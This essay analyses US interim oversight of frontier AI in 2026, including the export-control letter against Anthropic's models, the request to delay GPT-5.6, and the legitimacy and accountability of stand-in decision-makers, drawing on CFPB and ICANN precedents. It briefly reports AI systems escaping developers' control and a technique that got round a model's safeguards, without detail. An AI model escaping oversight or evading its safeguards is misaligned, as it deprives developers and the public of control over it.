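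Anthropic said the weakness was narrow. Its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reported that several less capable models, including some from competitors, could do everything Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report. The company argued that the government would essentially stop all new frontier releases if it applied the same standard to everyone. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe releases, but it wanted that power to come from a statute and to be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

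The public evidence supports Anthropic's position on the size of the risk, although much of it comes from Anthropic's own tests. More than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane. The government hasn't published a technical case that outsiders could compare with these claims.

Asked about this at the July hearing, Kessler said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members of Congress pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were CAISSI's job. Anthropic says CAISSI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards can still leave a serious gap. CAISSI had published nothing that would settle the matter, and Kessler's reported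 answers do not establish whether its staff examined the weakness before Lutnick sent the letter.

Some critics suspected that the government was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls and said they proved the Pentagon had been right to remove Anthropic. Rozenshtein also noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Two weeks later, though, the government asked OpenAI to hold back a comparable model. That makes it less likely that a grudge was the only motive, although the government made this request before OpenAI's launch, whereas it had given Anthropic an order after its model was already out.

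### The withdrawal on 30 June

The only formal remedy in the letter was to apply for a license. In practice, Anthropic negotiated. On 18 June, members of the House wrote to the Commerce Department to ask about its use of export law (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company that used Fable 5, sued to have the directive set aside (The Next Web, 2026).

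Lutnick relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June he let "certain trusted partners", including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again and exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, but Fable 5 stayed offline. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5, according to Bove. A Commerce spokesman told Fortune (2026) that in "just two weeks" the department had worked to protect both security and America's lead in AI.

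On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models. His letter lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The company had also trained a new safeguard that it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also flags more harmless coding requests, so the June decision still causes some users a small inconvenience.

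Access returned on 1 July. Legion then dropped its case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

The department reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and guarantees no notice, hearing or appeal. Customers had no formal say at any stage, even though some had built their businesses on the models.

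### GPT-5.6: a request instead of an order

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was still offline. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said publicly that it was limiting the release at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch.

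The public record does not identify who made the request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* cites a single anonymous source who attributes it to two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A source also told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. The stated reason was that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to know that its safeguards were adequate.

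OpenAI presented the limited launch as a short-term step while the government built the process that the June order called for. In a memo to staff, Altman said he had told the government that this was not OpenAI's preferred long-term arrangement. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, and GPT-5.6 came out the next day.

No official published a standard that the model had to meet, and nobody has explained what changed between 26 June and 8 July. OpenAI could not appeal because it had formally received only a request. The delay lasted less than two weeks, so it probably did the company only modest harm. A similar delay would do more harm to a smaller developer that depended on a single launch.

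### Is this licensing?

In May, Sacks had reportedly warned that voluntary reviews might turn into de facto licensing. After the June and July decisions, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this had happened. It conceded that no single step amounts to licensing, but argued that the administration now decides what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Spencer Fane reached a similar view from the companies' side, calling compliance "functionally mandatory".

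Kessler's testimony supports them. A congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward if the process was voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the route in the June order. Kessler, a senior official, publicly linked the voluntary process to the threat of export controls.

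There are also reasons to be careful with the label. Anthropic faced an actual license requirement for 18 days, but it covered access by foreigners. Domestic users lost the models because Anthropic couldn't separate the two groups. OpenAI faced no legal requirement. According to Axios's source, it had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown, so fear of the same treatment can't fully explain its cooperation. Google also gave the government early access to a model in July, with no reported dispute.

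A normal licensing system also protects applicants, usually through published criteria, a formal decision and some kind of appeal. Developers in the summer of 2026 had to wait for approval without any of these. "De facto licensing" fairly describes what the two companies experienced, as long as it doesn't imply that they had a licensee's rights.

The Center for American Progress says that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It objects that a president with a record of retaliation could use control over models secretly, for example by giving one political party early access to a model before an election. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

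### August: a framework that nobody published

The June order's 60 days ended on 1 August. Three days later, several companies reviewed a draft of the framework in Washington. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended, according to people familiar with the meeting cited in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The White House did not plan to publish the document. Forlini could not establish whether it was final, although the Center for American Progress later described it as reportedly finalized.

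It is also unclear why the White House kept the framework secret. The June order requires the tests of hacking ability to be classified, which makes sense if the results would help attackers, but it does not require the framework to be secret. The White House could presumably have published how long a review takes, who decides and what a developer can do if it disagrees, without revealing the tests.

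Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. On 9 September a group of advocacy organizations asked the President to release the framework, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They praised the administration's efforts on AI but wanted the review process to be public.

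Developers outside the meeting had a more practical problem. A company that wants to follow a voluntary procedure has to know what it is.

### CAISSI's missing director

CAISI might have given the process some continuity, but it had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. A Commerce official said Fall's appointment had been interim from the start (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

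NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head while continuing to run NIST. In July the Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but it had not done so by early November, when the Associated Press reported on the unit. The post does not require Senate confirmation, so the Vacancies Act's 210-day limit does not apply and Raman could remain acting head indefinitely.

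CAISSI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. For comparison, Anthropic's May funding round valued the company at $965 billion. OpenAI and others asked the government to give CAISSI more money and support.

Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the unit. Critics fear that political staff could change or suppress findings that are awkward for the industry, while others think that being closer to the President could bring CAISSI more influence and money. Two anonymous sources are weak evidence that control of the unit has changed, though their account fits the earlier report that Cairncross had helped stop its publications.

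### September to December: the accord and the auditors

On 29 September the White House announced another executive order and a voluntary accord with AI companies. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the Vice President praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them. ("Super intelligence" is the President's preferred term for AI in general.) SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord. Neither Microsoft nor Amazon, whose researchers had set off the June dispute, is on the list.

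The accord followed reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control. President Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but by early November his administration had not said how it would check that they were doing it.

A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, now handles the accord. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson are vice chairs. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. It has 120 days from then, until about mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI.

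At the same meeting, the task force asked the President's science advisers to study three kinds of risk: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use threats, and the control of AI models. The task force also aims to avoid "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. These tasks make it an advisory group rather than a regulator, although its members' ordinary jobs may give them considerable power over AI companies.

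The accord contained four commitments but no dates. On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines, which the White House published that evening. As Stan sets them out, each company will do the following:

| Due by | What the company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own staff team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
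| 31 December 2026 | Say which technical safety controls it plans, and when |
| 31 January 2027 | Put its own minimum standards for the controls into effect |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet to check compliance |

The companies must therefore hire auditors a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditors would presumably check. The gap may do little harm, because an audit takes time to prepare and a good auditor could point out weaknesses in a draft standard. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor calling the accord nonbinding, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

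The more serious weakness is that companies set their own minimum standards. Unless the task force or CAISSI sets a common standard, an auditor could find that a company had followed its own rules without establishing whether those rules were strict enough.

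## When an interim decision is legitimate

Anthropic switched off two models within hours of receiving the Commerce Department's June letter, and OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 when officials asked it to. Their compliance is only weak evidence that either company thought the government was entitled to decide, since a company may also obey because it fears the consequences of refusing.

People use "legitimate" in several senses, and a decision can be legitimate in one sense but not another. A decision is legally valid if the person who made it had the power to do so and used that power as the law requires. It is publicly accepted if people go along with it and regard the decision-maker as entitled to decide. It is morally justified if they have good reason to go along, even when they dislike the outcome. Legal validity is barely at issue in OpenAI's case, because a request has no legal force for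 a court to strike down, but it is still fair to ask whether the company had good reason to comply.

Opinion polls also can't establish that an interim decision is legitimate. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites one poll in which 57% of Americans favored immediate federal regulation of AI, and another in which 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. These are decent evidence that the public wants oversight, but not that it would accept a particular decision by a cabinet secretary, and the word "independent" suggests that many people had someone else in mind.

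### Input, output and process

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf set out the standard account of democratic legitimacy. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998), he wrote that a legitimating argument must establish a moral duty to obey binding collective decisions even when they conflict with a person's own preferences. He found two such arguments in Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people.

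Input legitimacy, or government by the people, means that decisions should come from the real preferences of those they bind, usually through elections and representatives. Output legitimacy, or government for the people, means that decisions should serve the common interest by solving problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot solve. Scharpf's idea of output legitimacy also included protection against officials who use their powers to benefit themselves and their clients or to harm minorities, so he counted constitutional rights and independent courts as part of it.

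Neither idea covers what happens between the election and the result. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added the quality of the process, which she called "throughput" legitimacy. She judged it by how efficient, accountable and transparent decision-making is, and by how open it is to organized groups outside government. Scholars often assume that good results can make up for little public participation, or the reverse. According to Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, a good process cannot make up for a lack of either, but a bad process can discredit both.

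When an oversight body does not yet exist, the main thing missing is a process for making decisions. A working AI safety board would have members who must deliberate and vote, rules for hearing the developer, and probably a duty to give reasons. Whoever decides in its place starts without any of these.

The effect on input is more mixed. If a legislature gave a decision to a board, anyone else who makes it departs from the legislature's choice. But the stand-in may be an elected president or a Senate-confirmed secretary, who is closer to the voters than a board of experts. There is almost no input when the developer decides for itself. Nobody can observe the output, meaning the results, on the day of the decision, with or without a board, but the checks against abuse are likely to be weaker without one.

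An interim decision-maker can replace some of the lost process fairly easily. It can hear the company's side before deciding and publish its reasons, since neither requires a quorum.

### The problem of the first decision

Even a well-designed board depends at first on decisions made without its authority. Somebody has to choose its first members, write its first rules and decide who may take part in its proceedings, and that person can't follow procedures the board hasn't adopted yet.

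Philosophers know this problem from the founding of states. In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau pointed out that a new people would need public spirit to set up good institutions, but that good institutions are what create public spirit. His solution was a lawgiver, an exceptional person who drafts the laws but has no right to enact them. The people still have to approve the laws, and because they cannot yet follow the reasons for them, the lawgiver persuades them by invoking the gods. This solution offers little help to a commerce department making interim decisions about AI.

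The political theorist Bonnie Honig argues that a state still faces the paradox after its founding, because birth and immigration keep adding citizens who never agreed to the laws and have not yet been shaped by them. If she is right, no institution has the complete authorization that critics might demand of an interim decision-maker, and a full board differs from an interim one only in how much authorization it has.

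Some interim authority is unavoidable, because someone must appoint members, hire staff and draft rules before a body can work. But that doesn't justify letting the same person decide the body's first real cases. The problem is milder for most AI regulators than for a new state, because a legislature already exists and can say who may act until the regulator opens. An official who wants to decide a real case without that permission must also show that the case can't wait.

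### The argument from necessity

The argument has five premises:

1. Waiting for the intended body would cause serious harm.
2. No authorized body can act in time.
3. The person who acts has some mandate or competence.
4. The measure goes no further than the gap requires.
5. The measure ends when the intended body can act.

If all five conditions hold, the people the decision binds have reason to accept it for now, though they remain free to contest it.

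A reasonable standard for interim decisions meant to prevent serious harm is that the official should identify a specific way the harm could happen, weigh it against the harm of acting, such as customers possibly losing a service they depend on, and publish as much as security allows. Publication matters because anyone who wants more power can predict a disaster, and when the evidence is secret, outsiders can't distinguish a real emergency from a pretext. Requiring proof of a catastrophe before anyone may prevent it would be reckless. But a general worry about powerful AI isn't enough, because it applies to every new frontier model and would justify emergency powers forever.

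**No authorized body in time.** Some authorized body nearly always exists, so the premise has to be that none can realistically be expected to deal with the problem in time. A court can issue an urgent order, but only under existing law. Congress usually doesn't act quickly, though it can pass a law in days when it wants to. The premise may hold on the evening when officials learn of a dangerous weakness but no longer hold three months later, if they haven't asked Congress for anything in the meantime.

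It would also be morally wrong to let a president who never nominates anyone to a board cite its empty seats as the reason for deciding alone. Kinane presents evidence that presidents use vacancies as a policy tool, so this is a practical concern. Accepting the argument from necessity regardless of who caused the gap would reward people for creating one.

But the people a dangerous model would hurt did not leave the seats empty, and it would be perverse to leave them unprotected in order to punish the president. It would be better to allow the protective measure but deny him any other advantage from it. For example, he could block the model for a short fixed period, but only while sending nominations to the Senate. If he refuses to nominate anyone, the second premise fails, because the lack of an authorized body is then his continuing choice.

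**Mandate or competence.** The weak point in this premise is that it accepts either one without the other. A secretary with a mandate but no technical help has to guess. A developer knows more about its model than anyone else, but nobody has given it authority over the public, and it profits from the release. The planned industry standards authority has a similar problem. Austin points out that FINRA, the body it is based on, works only because a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it, and that the AI version has no equivalent overseer.

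The premise holds if its requirements vary by case. Competence is enough to give advice or to run a test that a company has agreed to take. To bind people who have not agreed, a decision-maker needs a mandate from law or election and access to people who understand the system. A secretary with a mandate can therefore rely on a testing unit's expertise, but that expertise doesn't give the unit a mandate of its own.

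An interim decision is legitimate only if it goes no further than necessary. Nobody can measure a gap in oversight, so in practice the official who fills it also decides how big it is. The best available check is to ask whether a milder measure, such as limiting one feature of a model, could have achieved nearly the same protection. If so, the stronger measure went too far. This test works only if people judge measures by their effects, because a measure that is narrow on paper can still have very broad effects.

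An interim decision should have an **expiry date** that doesn't depend on when the intended body opens. Interim arrangements tend to last, and the person who benefits from one may be able to keep that body from ever opening. Because the measure could lapse while the danger remains, it would be safer for the date to force a fresh decision, preferably by someone other than the official who made the first one.

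### Congress plans ahead: the consumer finance bureau

The best-designed example comes from financial regulation. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and the U.S. Code authorizes the Treasury Secretary to perform the bureau's functions "under this part" until the Senate confirms its first director.

Those three words matter because the part of the law they refer to mostly moved existing powers to the bureau from seven other agencies, while the bureau's new powers are elsewhere. In January 2011 the inspectors general of the Treasury and the Federal Reserve Board told two House committee leaders that from 21 July 2011, when the transfer took effect, the Secretary could write rules under existing consumer laws and examine banks with more than $10 billion in assets (Thorson and Coleman, 2011). They said he generally could not use the new powers, such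 as prohibiting "abusive" practices or supervising financial companies that were not banks.

The Congressional Research Service's *Limitations on the Secretary of the Treasury’s Authority* gave much the same reading that May, but called the point "not beyond debate" and warned that the boundary might not always be clear in practice.

There is good reason for the statute to draw the line there, and doing so applies the fourth premise. Other agencies were already using the transferred powers, so consumers would have lost existing protection if nobody could use them after the move. Nobody had yet relied on the new powers, so those could wait for a properly appointed director.

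Officials also kept mostly to setting up the bureau. By May 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service, it had proposed no rules and taken no binding enforcement action. It was hiring people, collecting information about financial products and complaints, and talking to banks and consumer groups.

Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner delegated his interim authority to Elizabeth Warren, then a special adviser, and to other officials. Thorson and Coleman found no documentation of this apart from standing delegation orders. The Treasury's general counsel replied that the law allowed the delegation and did not require a written record. He may well have been right that the delegation was valid, but a bank that wanted to know who had made a decision affecting it would have had no document to consult. The Treasury did report regular supervision, including at least seven conversations between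 Warren and Geithner in her first few months.

A drawback of the limits was that payday lenders and mortgage brokers stayed outside the bureau's supervision while it had no director. The limits also gave Senate Republicans a reason to keep refusing to confirm one unless Congress changed the bureau's structure. President Obama bypassed them in January 2012 with a recess appointment, which the law firm Pillsbury considered important because Dodd-Frank restricted the bureau's powers until it had a director.

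So the rule against profiting from a gap can support either narrow or broad interim powers, because a president who doesn't want a board benefits from broad ones, and senators who don't want a regulator benefit from narrow ones. Whoever drafts an AI law has to guess which kind of obstruction is more likely.

Dodd-Frank's line between transferred and new powers would also be hard to copy for AI. Most of the consumer bureau's early powers came from other agencies. A frontier AI regulator's main powers would be new, so a stand-in limited to transferred powers would have almost none. The SAFE AI Act draft instead gives the Commerce Secretary its most drastic power first.

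### ICANN decides before it votes

No statute defined the interim powers of ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates internet domain names. In June 1998 the US government asked the internet community to form a body to take over this work. The computer scientist Jon Postel, who had long managed it under government contract, proposed ICANN and died that October. Supporters urged ICANN to start quickly. ICANN (1998) announced an Initial Board, with the technology publisher Esther Dyson as interim chair, that would serve only until a full board was in place, which it expected in the fall of 1999.

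ICANN's founding problem was real, because an election needs a list of voters and a voting procedure, and ICANN had neither until a board created them. Dyson acknowledged that hers was "a non-elected initial board" and said its method was to foster consensus and then recognize it, not to force it. That is sensible, but a board that decides for itself when consensus exists has a lot of freedom.

On 26 August 1999 the board went well beyond setting up elections. It adopted a dispute policy for registrars, the companies that sold names ending in .com, .net and .org (ICANN, *Uniform Dispute Resolution Policy for gTLD Registrars*, 1999). The policy was aimed mainly at cybersquatting, which means registering a name that matches another party's trademark, often in the hope of selling it to them. Registrars had to write the policy into their contracts, so it bound every customer who wanted a name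 with one of those endings. By 24 October the organization had moved on to implementing the policy (ICANN, *Implementation of Uniform Dispute Resolution Policy*, 1999).

The process was better than one might expect from an unelected board. The World Intellectual Property Organization had published recommendations, ICANN's own advisory body on domain names had submitted others, and the board required public comment on the implementing documents. The board wanted the drafting committee to consider non-commercial and individual interests as well as business ones. It also told the drafters to take account of legitimate non-commercial uses of a name and to guard against trademark owners who used the policy to take names in bad faith. However, individual name holders had no voting group in the advisory body.

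It is harder to show that the policy was necessary. Cybersquatting was costly, but American courts were already ruling against it, and about twenty registrars had agreed to adopt a model policy voluntarily. Congress passed its own law against cybersquatting that November. A national law is a poor fit for a worldwide naming system, and a lawsuit costs far more than an arbitration. These points show that the policy was useful, but not that it couldn't wait for an elected board.

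The public vote came in October 2000, more than a year after the policy. E-Commerce Times' *Hacker, Critic Elected to Domain Name Board* reports that over 76,000 members could vote to fill five of the 19 board seats. The winners would take office only after the November board meeting, too late to vote on another major decision, whether to add new top-level domains.

ICANN had agreed in correspondence that an elected board was its top priority, but ICANN (2000) announced that four of the original nine directors would stay until November 2002. Karl Auerbach, one of the newly elected directors, told The Register, "We knew this was going to happen." The site reported that ICANN had promised in 1998 to replace all the original directors by 30 September 2000.

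The argument from necessity justifies the initial board's work on membership and elections much better than it justifies the dispute policy. The board could have given the policy an expiry date, or promised its successors a fresh vote on it, with very little harm to trademark owners. The policy does seem to work tolerably well, since it is still in force, and perhaps an elected board would have adopted something similar.

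### The June letter, from both sides

Commerce Secretary Lutnick's export-control letter is the hardest of the three cases, because the possible harm was greater and the public evidence is thinner.

Lutnick's defenders have a respectable argument. Attackers could have exploited the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards within days, and Congress had not created a body to judge the risk. Lutnick had a mandate as a Senate-confirmed secretary relying on a statute. His measure was narrow as written and lasted only a short time.

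Critics can question nearly every step. If weaker models could do the same things, as Anthropic reported, the controls prevented little harm. Lutnick had a mandate but may have lacked the necessary expertise, since it is unclear whether government testers had examined the weakness beforehand. The restriction on foreigners shut out everyone, which officials could have foreseen by asking Anthropic. The measure ended in a negotiated deal, and none of the bodies meant to take over was ready.

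The administration also bore some responsibility for the gap, since the President had just chosen to rely on voluntary reviews. But Congress hadn't passed a law either, and the administration didn't obviously gain from the lack of a regulator that June. So the objection that no one should profit from a gap they helped create counts somewhat against the letter but isn't decisive.

The most avoidable failure was not explaining the decision. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) treats a governance decision as legitimate only if those it binds can assess the reasons for it and could reasonably accept them. Anthropic knew roughly what worried the government, but its customers lost access to the models without any official account of why. The department was sensible to keep secret how to exploit the weakness, but it could still have said what kind of harm it feared and what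 would end the restriction.

On the public record, the argument from necessity supports a pause of perhaps a few days while experts checked Amazon's report, but not an open-ended license requirement without stated reasons. Classified evidence could change the judgment of how large the danger was, but it would not explain why the public was told so little.

### Can expertise or good results replace the board?

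If the government's testers understand frontier models better than any board would, and their decisions turn out well, one could argue that concern about mandates is misplaced and an empty board doesn't matter much. Schmidt notes that scholars similarly base the legitimacy of unelected EU institutions, such as the European Central Bank, mostly on how well their policies perform.

Good results alone can't make an interim decision legitimate. When officials block a model, nobody has seen the results yet, so they can't be the reason to accept the decision. The results may also stay unclear afterwards, because nobody can observe the attacks that a blocked model would have made possible.

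Expertise is at least available when an interim decision is made, but it answers only some of the questions. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2022) examines the EU's AI Act when it was still a proposal and identifies choices that depend on values, including how to combine different harms in one measure, how to balance conflicting rights and how much risk is acceptable. The paper is about fundamental rights, where values clash more openly than in a test of hacking ability, but deciding how much hacking ability is too much also requires a value judgment.

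Austin quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in exchange for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. He may be right, but knowing how to build a model gives neither him nor a government scientist any special standing to make that trade for everyone else. Internet Policy Review's *Regulating AI without the people* makes a related argument about the EU, that AI policy loses legitimacy when it excludes the people it affects.

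Expert agencies that command respect usually rely on more than expertise. Rost rates the legitimacy of the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of AI medical devices as adequate, though his scale is one person's judgment. He cites evidence that any qualified person can review and public advisory meetings, but also decades of legislative mandate, under which the agency's scientists work within limits that Congress set.

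Staff without a board can use their knowledge to establish whether a safeguard fails, publish what they find, and apply a threshold that a legislature or an earlier board has chosen. If no one with a mandate has chosen a threshold, the staff's findings are a reason for a developer to reconsider a release, but they don't give the staff a right to forbid it.

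## Who can call the interim decision-maker to account

An official may have a good reason to decide in place of a board that doesn't exist yet and still decide badly, so somebody needs to be able to examine the decision afterwards. Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as an official or an agency, and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgment. The actor may also face consequences.

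The consequences can be informal, and someone other than the forum can impose them. For example, many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone, but a critical report may lead parliament to press a minister, who then presses the agency. Bovens argues that some consequence must still be possible, because otherwise the official is only supplying information.

Legitimacy is separate from accountability. A minister who used a board's powers without permission and had to resign after a parliamentary inquiry would have been held accountable for an illegitimate decision. A secretary could also be fully justified in blocking a dangerous model and never have to explain the decision to anyone. Bovens expects accountability to help legitimacy indirectly, because people may accept authority more readily when they can question it.

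Transparency gives a forum information but doesn't create the forum. If the White House had published its framework for reviewing AI models, developers would have known the procedure but might still have had nobody to complain to. Consultation is different because it happens before the decision. ICANN's interim board invited comments on its domain-name policy, but this gave commenters no power over the directors afterwards.

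### What goes missing along with the body

Sometimes the missing body would itself have been the forum. A developer would have had to explain its safety evidence to an AI board, which could have refused the release. Without the board, the developer can still publish a safety report, but it doesn't need anyone to accept the report before release. The auditors that six American companies promised to appoint by the end of 2026 may fill part of this gap, since Bovens accepts that an actor can impose an obligation on itself. But a company that chooses its own auditor has considerable influence over its forum, and because the accord is nonbinding, a critical audit may lead to nothing worse than embarrassment.

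In other cases the missing body would have made the decision itself, and its members' votes would have been on record. When several offices improvise a decision instead, outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. Bovens adds that organizations end up with "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions" because people often leave before anyone can see whether their ideas worked.

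The restrictions on Fable 5 are an example. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, but Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the export control bureau, told Congress that assessing the risk was CAISSI's job. Each office may have described its own role accurately, but no one appearing before Congress would explain the technical case.

Bovens sets out four ways for a forum to deal with many hands, and most of them work badly here:

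- It can hold the whole organization responsible, which is impossible if the organization doesn't exist yet.
- It can hold every member responsible. That is reasonable for a small board that votes together, but not for officials scattered across several departments.
- It can judge each person by what he or she actually did. Bovens considers this the fairest approach, but it needs a record of individual contributions, which improvised decisions may not leave.
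- It can hold the most senior person responsible for everything.

The last approach is the usual one in government and probably the most practical in an interim period, though it fails when nobody knows whom to hold responsible. Lutnick could reasonably answer for the June letter because his name was on it, even if he knew little about the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards.

Other forums may also rely on records that the missing body used to produce. Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration's accountability for AI medical devices as strong, partly because the agency reviews evidence before approval, publishes summaries of its decisions and keeps a database of adverse events. Its advisory committees and Congress can question it about these records, and it can recall a device. He rates accountability for the sentencing algorithms used in some American courts as strained, even though the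 underlying statistics are simple, because companies treat their methods as trade secrets and no one systematically investigates errors. For frontier models, the closest equivalent to the FDA's records was CAISSI's publications, which have been halted. Without them, it is harder for Congress, the press and the courts to hold the interim decision-maker to account.

### Three arrangements compared

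How much accountability remains depends on who makes the interim decision. The table compares two real cases with a hypothetical one. The real cases are Arvind Raman's position as acting head of CAISSI while he also runs its parent agency, NIST, and the request that OpenAI hold back GPT-5.6. In the hypothetical case, the Commerce Secretary has delegated in writing to a career scientist the power to decide whether a model needs an export license.

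| | Career official with a written delegation | Acting head who also runs the parent agency | Informal request by political staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | The official, with the Secretary still responsible | The acting head | Reportedly two White House offices, with no person named |
| To whom do they answer? | Their superiors and, through the Secretary, Congress | The Commerce Secretary, with one supervisor fewer | The President, and perhaps nobody else |
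| By what standard? | The delegation and the law behind it | The unit's existing rules and instructions from above | None that anyone has published |
| On what record? | The delegation order and a case file | Internal test results | The company's statements and leaks |
| With what consequence? | A superior can reverse the decision or withdraw the power | Loss of the acting role, possibly not of the main job | Embarrassment, if the story comes out |

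The delegated official looks best on accountability, but only if the delegation is properly documented. Documentation was the weak point of Elizabeth Warren's interim role at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

An acting head who also runs the parent agency is easy to identify but harder to supervise. In Bovens's account of a chain of command, a manager answers to the person above and is the forum to which the people below answer. NIST's director would normally question CAISSI's director and could overrule a poor decision. When one person does both jobs, he reviews his own work. This need not involve misconduct, and a senior scientist might protect the unit better than a junior one. The lack of separate review would matter most if CAISSI's findings were awkward for NIST or the Commerce Department. If the unit also reports informally to a White House office, as two former officials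 said, its formal chain of command may not show who gives the instructions.

The informal request does worst on almost every question, in large part because it lacks paperwork. *The Permissibility of Acting Officials* (Mendelson, 2020) describes a challenge to asylum policies issued under Ken Cuccinelli, the acting immigration chief. The judge accepted that one of them was a significant change in policy but found that the court could not review it because nobody had put it in writing. Officials who expect the same treatment have a reason to avoid putting things in writing. The public learned of the government's request for limits on GPT-5.6 because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

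White House staff work for an elected president, so the request is tied to voters more directly than a career scientist's decision would be. Bovens would count that link in the arrangement's favor from a democratic perspective. From what he calls a constitutional perspective, accountability is meant to stop abuses of power, and a forum that the President doesn't control helps to do that.

### How far the substitutes reach

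**Congress** can question officials in public, and the July hearing with Kessler is the most useful public record of how the Commerce Department used its powers. But Mendelson argues that congressional oversight tends to follow scandals and the demands of well-organized groups. Confirmation hearings are more regular. At Scott Gottlieb's hearing to lead the Food and Drug Administration, for example, senators pressed him on opioid abuse. Historically, about 23% of non-routine agency nominations have failed. CAISSI's director faces no confirmation hearing because the post doesn't require one.

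**The Government Accountability Office** (GAO) monitors acting officials more directly. According to its *Federal Vacancies Reform Act* page, GAO reports breaches of the Act's time limits to the President and Congress and, when Congress asks, decides whether an agency has complied. It can't remove the official. In early 2023, the Biden administration argued that the time limits restart when a new president takes office. GAO disagreed and reported the resulting violations, according to Government Executive (2023), but it couldn't make the administration accept its reading.

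GAO's reports can also come late. In January 2025, GAO reported that Susan Davies had served unlawfully as an acting assistant attorney general from January to March 2024. She had stopped using the title about ten months before the report. Such delays may occur partly because GAO relies largely on agencies to report their own vacancies, as Satya Thallam points out in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Void Where Not Prohibited* (2026).

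A case at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) shows more clearly what the Government Accountability Office (GAO) can and cannot settle. After FEMA's head resigned in January 2025, Cameron Hamilton and then David Richardson ran the agency as the "Senior Official Performing the Duties of the Administrator." House members asked GAO about Hamilton's appointment that month and about Richardson's in May. GAO issued its decision, *Department of Homeland Security* (2026), on 28 May 2026, sixteen months after the first request, when both men had left the role.

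GAO found no violation. Neither man had been formally named acting administrator, so the Vacancies Act did not govern their appointments. Thallam's list of violations includes the FEMA decision by mistake. The department answered GAO's questions about Hamilton but not about Richardson, and GAO never established exactly when Richardson stopped. Hamilton's start date was also unclear, since the department said he took over on 20 January, while an archived FEMA web page listed a regional administrator in the role the next day. The Act's limit on acting service would have expired that November, but an official was still performing the administrator's duties in May 2026.

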